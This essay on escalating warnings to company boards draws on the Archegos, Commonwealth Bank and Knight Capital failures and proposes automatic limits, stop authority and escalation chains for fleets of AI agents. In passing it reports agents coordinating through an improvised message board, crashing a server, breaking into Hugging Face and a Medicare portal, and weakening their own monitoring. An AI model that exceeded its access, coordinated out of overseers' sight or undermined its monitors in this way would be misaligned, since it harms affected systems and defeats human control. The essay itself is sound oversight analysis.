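In September 2020, Archegos came before a new committee of senior investment bank executives, which Credit Suisse had created to catch risky clients after losing $214 million on another one. The committee set no deadline and did not discuss Archegos again until March 8, 2021. By then Archegos held positions of about $20 billion in the bank's swap book, four times as much as the next-largest client. The committee wanted stricter margin terms within a couple of weeks or, failing that, another $250 million from Archegos. Staff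 had already sent Archegos a proposal that would have required about $1.3 billion immediately, but Credit Suisse never collected even the $250 million.

Under the committee's rules, a case went up to the investment bank's chief executive only if the members could not agree. They agreed, so the committee became "the end of the escalation process". The investment bank's chief executive and the chief risk officer of the whole group both recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of March 24, two days before the default.

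Archegos appeared 45 times in the papers of lower-level risk committees in 2020 and 2021, usually on crowded slides, but the minutes of only eight meetings mention it. The data in those papers were four to six weeks old. The board's papers named Archegos once, in December 2020, on page 47 of an appendix, and the minutes record no discussion of it.

Four directors from the bank's group and subsidiary boards oversaw this report, so they had some interest in showing that nobody had told the board. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article in Risk.net, criticizes the report for omitting an American rule that requires a unit's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on its risks. Someone senior may therefore have had the warning in writing, which would make the case worse but would not change where the discussion stopped.

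An AI company's safety committee could fail in the same way if it passed only its disagreements to the board. Directors have more reason to hear about a weak test result that everyone on the committee has accepted than about amere disagreement. Each step in an escalation chain, the ordered set of people and bodies to whom a warning passes, should have a time limit and a trigger based on fact rather than on disagreement. For example, a company could send the board every risk limit that has been exceeded for more than 30 days. Archegos was over its simulated-loss limit almost every week from July 2020, so under this rule the directors would have been told seven months before the default.

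### Commonwealth Bank: a committee that did not press for repair

At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the warnings did reach a board committee. Internal auditors gave the bank's controls against money laundering a "Red" rating, their most serious, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In 2017 AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces Australia's money-laundering laws, took the bank to court. The banking regulator, APRA, then appointed three people to find out how this had happened at a successful bank.

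*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) found that part of the problem was that the audit committee knew about faults but did not insist that they be fixed. The second Red audit report said that a problem from 2013 had made no progress because nobody was responsible for it. The third found that significant problems from both earlier audits remained. Yet most committee members had read only summaries, and few had asked for the full reports. The committee, which described its own approach as a "light hand on the tiller", did not routinely require the managers responsible for the faults to appear before it. It also received no figures on overdue fixes and took no part in approving extensions.

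With so little pressure from above, managers took longer to resolve the most serious problems, and the time needed rose from 200 to 275 days over three years. When auditors checked progress on five money-laundering problems in December 2014, they also found that managers had closed four without fully dealing with the risk.

The board's audit committee discussed the second Red report in August 2015 but did not formally refer it to the board's risk committee, even though the chair of each committee sat on the other. Reports to the risk committee did not show how serious the matter was until November 2016. Risk committee members who were not on the audit committee could not remember receiving the Red reports.

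Directors had trouble challenging what they heard. Some people at the bank described the atmosphere as "intimidating", because the executives were highly intelligent and inclined to reassure. In one case, managers told the audit committee essentially only the good news from an outside review. Laker and colleagues did not find this to be systematic. They were independent of the bank, read its minutes and interviewed its directors, so their account deserves more trust than Credit Suisse's report on itself.

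Credit Suisse's directors needed more information, but the Commonwealth Bank's audit committee had already received the main warning three times, and a fourth report would probably have gone unaddressed too. The committee needed to make managers explain delays in person and to track each fix until somebody had tested it. APRA (2018) accepted a legally enforceable undertaking from the bank, which says it has since carried out all 35 of the inquiry's recommendations. An AI company could adopt a simple version of this oversight now by allowing only the board's audit committee to extend the deadline for fixing a serious finding.

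### The boards above AI developers

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had lacked basic information about the company. The board learned from Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT, she said, and Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

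Toner was defending her own decision. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that a law firm's review had found the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. His reply addressed the previous board's reasons, but not what it had been told.

OpenAI has since given its directors much more power. The first version of its Safety and Security Committee, described by OpenAI (2024), included Altman and could only make recommendations. Within months it was independent of management and could delay a release. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms published by Delaware News (2025) when the company restructured, the committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

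The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. Testimony about actual delays is better evidence that the committee can delay a model than a written power is, although it is unclear which models were delayed or how long the delays lasted.

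A bigger concern is that the committee hears mostly from the people it oversees, because OpenAI arranged for company leaders to brief it on safety tests before major releases. Not For Private Gain points out that all the committee's members are part-time and found no public sign that it has its own staff. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He can understand a technical report without a manager's help, but he is only one person and has another job.

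The other developers' boards have broader duties and less specific powers. The entries for Anthropic rely partly on the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten. The entries for Alphabet and Meta draw on their 2025 proxy statements.

| Body | What it sees | Can it delay or veto a release? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Managers' briefings on safety tests; its chair can observe the company's board meetings | Yes | Part-time members, no known staff |
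| Anthropic's board | Managers' decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards, with the evidence, before they take effect | Only through its general power over managers | The founders' special shares |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same decisions and evidence | No, but it chooses some directors | Founders and employees can together overrule it |
| Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee | Reports on major risks from managers and auditors | No specific power; the full board can overrule managers | Two founders hold most of the votes |
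| Meta's Audit and Risk Oversight Committee | Reports on major risks from managers and auditors | No specific power; the full board can overrule managers | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |

A director at Meta who blocked a release against Zuckerberg's wishes could lose their seat at the next shareholders' meeting. The independent committee that the White House Accord calls for would not change that. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the company's directors, which protects them better, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

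### Are warnings getting through?

The Hugging Face incident shows the lower steps in unusual detail. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents in separate test environments were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible.

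People noticed and recorded the warning but rated it too low. It is not known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard anything before the break-in. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, which is useful but comes after the decisions that mattered.

Less is known about the breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the portal in June and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

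These two dates are not enough to show what went wrong inside OpenAI. If staff discovered the breach in June, they or their managers kept it from the government for at least two months. If they found it only in September, monitoring failed. OpenAI should publish the date staff discovered the breach and the date any director first heard of it, so that others can tell which happened. Late discovery is plausible, because OpenAI was still disclosing old cases that autumn. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) counts 19 published cases, most from May or June.

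American state laws now set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The gap in the Medicare case was at least 63 days (June 30 to September 1), more than four times California's limit and 21 times New York's.

The two laws serve only as a benchmark here. Both require companies to report to state authorities, not to a foreign government whose system an agent has entered. California's definition of a critical incident also centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects might not count. California's reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, so a company that looks for incidents less carefully has more time to report them.

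The deadlines could still help directors. Seventy-two hours is far shorter than the gap between board meetings, so a company that tells its board about incidents only at meetings may inform New York first. A sensible company would phone the chair of its safety committee on the day it starts preparing its report to the state, because it would be embarrassing for a director to learn of an incident from a regulator.

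Recent resignations are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterward and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

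A resignation shows that someone gave up on changing the company from inside, but not that the warning never reached the board, because the directors may have heard it and disagreed. Robinson's departure deserves more attention from OpenAI's board because Robinson was in charge of the safety reports and would know what they left out. The committee could ask Robinson about any omissions.

Doubts seem to extend well beyond two people. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold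 back.

Neither reply addresses whether the directors knew how many of their staff felt this way. They could find out in a week with an anonymous survey that goes straight to the board. If the results differed sharply from what the executives had told them, they would know that something was keeping staff concerns from reaching the board.

### Remedies and their costs

The usual first remedy is to give the heads of risk and audit direct access to the board. This costs almost nothing, but a person who fears the chief executive may never use it. The Parliamentary Commission and the Commonwealth Bank inquiry both wanted directors to approve any removal of the head of compliance, which would make it safer for that person to speak up.

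Holding private sessions without executives at every meeting also helps, because nobody then has to ask for one, and asking can look like an accusation. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk committee never met its chief risk officer alone. Executives may resent criticism they cannot answer, so the chair should put serious complaints to them afterward without saying who made them.

A company can also require that the board hear about every formal objection that managers overrule. This might have worked at Credit Suisse. In February 2021, risk staff proposed that Archegos put up another $1 billion in margin. The business side rejected the proposal because it was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million. A report on that dispute would have reached the directors about a month before the default. But the rule also gives both sides a reason to accept a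 bad compromise, since a withdrawn objection never has to be reported. The report to the board should therefore include what the risk team first asked for.

Whistleblowing channels are for warnings that managers have suppressed. They work only if people trust them, and trust tends to be lowest among the people who have the information. In a survey for the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, 95% of executive general managers were confident that the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct, but only 68% of middle managers were. Investigating mistaken complaints takes time, and a complaint about an unreleased model may contain secrets. The quarterly reports to directors that California requires are also slow for a company that releases a model every month.

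The most valuable remedy for an AI company would be three or four engineers who work for the board. With access to test results and incident records, they could read what the summaries leave out and explain to a director why "credential reuse" is alarming. A frontier developer could easily afford their salaries. The main danger is that they could become a second risk department that managers consult and then blame. They should therefore be free to ask questions and report to directors, but should not approve anything. Fixed terms would make them less likely to grow too close to the people they question.

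Directors could also receive too many reports. Senior employees at Credit Suisse said they got so many that they could not digest them, and Archegos was in those reports. An AI company with thousands of agents could produce even more. Suppose it logs 10,000 incidents in a quarter, ten of them serious, and a good automatic filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The directors would then receive about 109 alerts, only nine of them about serious incidents. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 18 hours.

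The board's technical staff could spend those 18 hours instead and pass on the dozen most serious warnings, which would take the directors two hours. A few types of warning should skip this selection because the staff might misjudge them too: harm to someone outside the company, a limit exceeded for more than 30 days, a changed safety threshold, and a serious audit finding that recurs. Each should reach the directors with the name of the person responsible and a date for the fix, and stay on the agenda until someone independent has confirmed that the fix works.

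## Stopping fast-moving systems before the board can meet

A warning that reaches a director within a day can still come too late. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million when it lost control of an automated trading system for about 45 minutes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the failure and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

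Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. The system still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the installation.

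When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server switched on the old function, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders. Knight turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the trading system and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody had the job of acting on them.

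Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening, in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy, and was not connected to the system that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cutoff at the account's limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

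Knight's engineers tried to repair the system while it traded instead of disconnecting it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run the old function too. If losses grew at a steady rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. The SEC concluded that the engineers had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

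Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it had one for some of one trading group's strategies. Its compliance staff had led a review of its controls in 2011, but the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

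### Controls that act before the order

The SEC had adopted its market-access rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010. The rule requires a broker to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an abnormal price or size, or looks like a duplicate. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

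An AI company could put similar controls between its agents and the systems they act on, to check each action before it takes effect. The controls would also track the agents' combined actions, because a thousand agents can each stay within an individual limit and still do great damage together. The agents must not be able to change these controls, since OpenAI has reported agents weakening their own monitoring.

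Such a rule is not enough on its own. Most of the market-access rule had applied to Knight for over a year before the accident. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate, but because of a drafting error, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Some brokers still have weak trading controls. *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists firms with unreasonable capital limits and firms whose price controls leave out some types of order. Others let an exchange set their limits. A limit too high to ever take effect gives no protection, even though it looks fine in a compliance review.

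### What a delay costs

The harm done during a delay depends on how fast the agents work. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour and one action in 10,000 does harm. Together they take 60,000 actions an hour, six of them harmful. The table shows how much harm they do before someone stops them, with a second column for ten times as many agents.

| Who stops the agents | Delay | Harmful actions by 1,000 agents | Harmful actions by 10,000 agents |
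|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | 1 minute | 0.1 | 1 |
| On-call officer | 30 minutes | 3 | 30 |
| Executive committee | 1 day | 144 | 1,440 |
| Board | 1 week | 1,008 | 10,080 |

AI companies already run agents on this scale. Anthropic used about 950 agents for 21 hours to search DNA databases, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026). OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work largely on their own for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move, according to *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (Smithsonian Magazine).

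At the invented rates above, the first run would have produced about 120 harmful actions and the second about 5,280. Both were research projects, and their real rates were probably much lower. But an executive committee that needed a day to meet would have met only after the first run had ended, and a board that needed a week would have met after both had ended.

The illustration is too simple in two ways. First, harm rarely arrives at an even rate. Knight's old code did nothing for nine years and then sent millions of orders in less than an hour. Second, the delay starts with the first harmful action, before the alarm sounds. If an alarm takes four hours to sound and an officer responds 30 minutes later, the 1,000 agents will have taken 27 harmful actions instead of three. To limit harm, a company therefore has to detect it quickly as well as respond quickly.

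### When to stop before asking

When an alarm sounds, the person on duty can stop the agents immediately or let them run while asking someone more senior. Asking first is expensive if the alarm is real, because the harm continues until the answer comes. Stopping first is expensive if the alarm is false. The person should stop the agents before asking when

P × h × T > (1 − P) × C

Here P is the chance that the alarm is real, h is the harm per hour if it is, T is the hours it takes to get an answer, and C is the cost of a needless stop. The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of a needless stop. The formula leaves out the cost of stopping when the alarm is real, because the company would then have to stop the agents anyway.

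Suppose an alarm suggests that the 1,000 agents have begun to take a total of six harmful actions an hour, each costing $10,000, so h is $60,000. A needless stop costs $20,000, and the chance that the alarm is real is 20%. If a senior officer can answer in half an hour, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × $60,000 × 0.5 = $6,000, and stopping has an expected cost of 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000, so it is better to ask first. If only a committee can answer, and it takes a day, the expected cost of waiting rises to $288,000, so it is better to stop first. The two costs are equal when an answer takes 80 minutes.

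The formula also implies that the company should stop the system first when the chance that an alarm is real exceeds C ÷ (C + h × T).

| Who has to answer | Time to answer | Harm during that time if the alarm is real | Stop first if the chance of a real alarm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call officer | 30 minutes | $30,000 | 40% |
| Executive committee | 1 day | $1.44 million | 1.4% |
| Board | 1 week | $10.08 million | 0.2% |

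When the only people who can decide are slow to answer, staff should stop the agents on a faint suspicion. But they will be reluctant if restarting is slow too. If idle agents cost $5,000 an hour and nobody can restart them for a day, a needless stop costs $120,000 instead of $20,000, and the threshold in the middle row rises from 1.4% to about 7.7%. A company that wants its staff to stop agents readily needs a quick way to restart them after a false alarm.

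The rule is least useful when nobody knows P, as with a new kind of agent that has no history of alarms. The company can still calculate the threshold and ask whether anyone is confident that the chance of a real problem is below it. If the threshold is 1.4%, few engineers would be. A threshold of 40% is harder to apply, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the chance is above or below it.

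Irreversible harm is a bigger problem for the rule, which assumes that the company can put a price on the harm. Money can't bring back a dead patient, and the company can't undo the theft of a model's weights once someone has copied them. The company should require approval before an agent takes any action that could cause such harm.

Halting an agent can be dangerous, for example when it is managing a hospital's drug supply or is halfway through moving a database. Such an agent needs a safe state that its operators have tested, such as finishing the current transaction and then only reading data, or handing its work to people or simpler software. A halt also does not undo what has already happened. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

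### Oversight fixed in advance

Several authors came to similar conclusions in 2026. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot oversee agents only by reacting to the agents' actions. Approving every action removes the benefit of having an agent. Watching for patterns preserves that benefit, but a harmful pattern may become clear only after the damage is done.

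One example is an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a good reason, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The professor would object to this pattern, but no single refusal looks wrong, and a limit on individual actions would not catch the pattern.

Baum and colleagues would have the professor write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should respect, and when it must hand a decision back. Triggers could include uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or signs of drift. The professor would then inspect the results and revise the instructions. People who set an agent's limits would have to answer for what it does even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is a sensible standard for directors, who will usually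 be unavailable when an agent fails.

In January, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) turned similar ideas into official advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance for organizations, so companies don't have to follow it. In July, Raji and Bashir (2026) wrote in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* that it appeared to be the only formal framework devoted to agentic AI.

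The framework recommends that organizations give agents only the tools and data they need, require human approval for irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletions, and decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review. Serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it, and a catastrophic malfunction may call for terminating the agent and switching to a fallback.

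This advice is sound, but it has gaps when judged against the three lines model. The January version puts board members, senior executives and department heads in one group of "key decision makers", who together set the limits and escalation processes. A board that wants to check its executives needs a separate role. The framework also recommends regular audits of human oversight, but its sample division of responsibilities does not include internal auditors. Its advice on halting agents sets no deadlines and does not specify who may restart them.

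IMDA published a revised version in May, with company case studies that include a control much like the market-access rule. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the amount it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives employees' bank details. The design does not rely on the agent to stay within its limits, though this description is the company's own.

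*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes giving agents more freedom in four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act alone within set rules. An agent would advance by showing that it is reliable. The company's ability to stop the agent should matter just as much, because even a reliable agent can do a lot of damage overnight if nobody can stop it.

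None of these proposals has much evidence yet. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument, Cheng and colleagues illustrate their framework with an email agent they do not test, and Singapore's case studies come from the companies involved.

### A specimen escalation chain

Under the three lines model, each company writes its own rules on vetoes and deadlines. The chain below is one possible set of rules for agents' live actions. The deadlines are suggestions, and a company should shorten them if its agents work faster or can do more harm.

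| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | An agent tries something outside its permissions, the agents together reach a limit, or a monitor goes silent | Before the action takes effect, or within a minute if a monitor is silent | The action stays blocked and the affected agents pause |
| On-call officer, with stop authority | An automatic pause, a serious alert, or a call from any employee | 30 minutes | All agents of that kind stop |
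| Review body, with restart authority | Any stop, whether by the officer or by default | 24 hours | The agents stay stopped, and the chair of the board's safety committee gets a phone call |
| Board's safety committee | An override, a proposed change to a limit, or a request for an irreversible step | 72 hours | The override ends, the limit stays as it was, and the step does not happen |

Before any of this happens, the board approves the limits and decides which steps count as irreversible. An override is a manager's decision to let agents run after the chain has stopped them. A company needs a way to override a stop because halting an agent can be dangerous, but the committee should hear of every override on the same day. For agents that are dangerous to halt, "stop" in the table means going to the tested safe state.

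Different people should have the authority to stop agents and to restart them, because the two decisions require different evidence. An officer should be able to stop the agents on suspicion alone, but restarting them requires knowing what went wrong and whether the repair works. An officer whose decision to stop the agents has cost the company money may be too eager to restart them, and so may the engineers who caused the fault. The Hugging Face break-in came after OpenAI had restarted its tests in just three days.

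The officer should come from the first line, because someone who does not know the systems could not respond in 30 minutes. The company must promise not to punish officers for false alarms raised in good faith. The review body should be mainly second-line staff, with an engineer from another project. The project's own engineers would give evidence but not vote.

To limit the disruption from false alarms, the review body can approve in advance a short list of harmless causes, such as a scheduled test, for which the officer may lift an automatic pause. Internal auditors take no part in these decisions, but they check the records afterward and test the chain with unannounced drills.

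### One incident, step by step

Suppose the company in the earlier example has 1,000 agents managing its customers' data storage. At 2:12 on a Saturday morning, a faulty update to their instructions causes them to delete ten backups a minute to free up space. The board has approved a limit of 20 backup deletions an hour across all the agents.

At 2:14 the agents reach the limit. The software blocks the next deletion, pauses every agent that can delete files and pages the on-call officer. The officer answers at 2:38, six minutes before the deadline. Without the limit, the agents would have deleted about 260 backups by then.

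The officer finds that all 1,000 agents have the new instructions, including those that cannot delete anything, and stops them all. The officer does not try to repair anything, because the agents are no longer doing harm and a hasty repair could make matters worse, as it did at Knight.

The review body meets at nine. The engineers blame the update, so they want to restore the old instructions and restart every agent. The review body first asks them to reproduce the fault on a copy of the system and show that the old instructions do not cause it. At four in the afternoon, the review body lets 100 agents restart but does not allow them to delete anything.

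The head of product thinks this is too slow, because customers are waiting. The chief executive agrees and restarts the other 900 agents that evening, also without giving them permission to delete. This is an override, so the committee's chair hears about it the same day. The committee confirms it on Sunday.

The chief executive also wants the limit raised to 500 deletions an hour so that the agents can catch up. Two directors are traveling, and the committee does not answer within 72 hours, so the limit stays at 20. Some customers wait longer for free space, which is a real harm, but a much smaller one than losing hundreds of backups.

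The company still loses 20 backups. The board accepted a loss of that size when it approved the limit, whether or not the directors realized it. Managers should therefore present every limit to the board as the most the company could lose before the agents stop, rather than as a technical setting.

### Where the chain could fail

Too many false alarms would make such a chain unworkable. Suppose the company has 100 serious alarms a year and only five are real. Using the costs from the earlier example, stopping first every time would waste 95 × $20,000, or $1.9 million a year. Letting the agents run while a committee took a day to answer would cost 5 × $1.44 million, or $7.2 million. Letting them run while an officer took 30 minutes to answer would cost 5 × $30,000, or $150,000. The company could spend well over a million dollars a year on having officers available around the clock and still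 spend less than it would by stopping first every time. However, the agents should not be able to take irreversible actions while the officer is deciding.

Managers will also press for higher limits, especially after a few needless stops. JPMorgan's managers raised limits that the London traders had exceeded, and FINRA's findings suggest that brokers still set some of theirs too loosely. Some increases will be justified, because a limit that suited 100 agents may be far too low for 1,000. Under the chain, managers have to ask the committee before they raise a limit, and no reply counts as a refusal. The committee should also see how often the old limit took effect and how many of those stops were needless. A temporary increase should end on a fixed date, so that managers have to ask again.

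People who approve agents' actions can easily stop paying attention. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will rubber-stamp whatever an AI system suggests. The May version of Singapore's framework recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything in two seconds is probably not reading the requests. But a low rejection rate could also mean the agent is performing well. Including a few deliberately bad requests among the real ones would help the company tell the difference.

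Asking people to approve fewer things helps too. Tencent's coding agent, another of the framework's case studies, can read files freely but needs approval to change them or run commands. It can request approval again for a command the user already approved if a new version looks suspicious. GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, found that constant requests tired its reviewers. It now lets users run agents in isolated environments where some commands need no approval.

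Monitors can also fail. Knight's fell behind when trading was heaviest. The May version of Singapore's framework, unlike the January version, recommends blocking actions by default when the approval system fails or no supervisor is reachable. This makes agents safer, but a broken monitor can then halt much of the company's work, and an attacker could disable the monitor to cause such a halt. A company that relies heavily on its agents needs a second monitor and staff who can still do the most important work themselves. The framework warns that these skills fade as agents take over.

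The second monitor should work differently from the first, so that a single cause does not make both fail. For example, a simple counter can flag when an agent makes more than twenty deletions in an hour. It cannot assess whether a deletion is wise, but an agent cannot change the count by giving a persuasive explanation.

Counters would not detect the professor's agent turning away students. To catch harm that builds up slowly, someone who did not write the agents' instructions should regularly review what the agents have done as a group, perhaps every week. That person should have the same right as any employee to contact the on-call officer.

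The hardest objection is that directors may approve a long list of limits that managers propose and engineers understand, without knowing what the numbers mean themselves. The directors would then appear to be in control while ratifying decisions that others had already made. Baum and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which no mechanism can make an agent follow the limits. They call this "articulated intent without operative anticipatory oversight".

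This objection is right about most of the list. Directors cannot judge whether 20 deletions an hour is better than 30, and should not try, but they can judge whether the company could survive the largest loss the limits allow, who may stop the agents at night, and which actions nobody could undo. They can also ask for a drill in which an agent deliberately breaks a limit on a test system while they time the company's response. If stopping the agent takes 40 minutes when managers said it would take no more than one, directors can understand the problem without an engineer's help.
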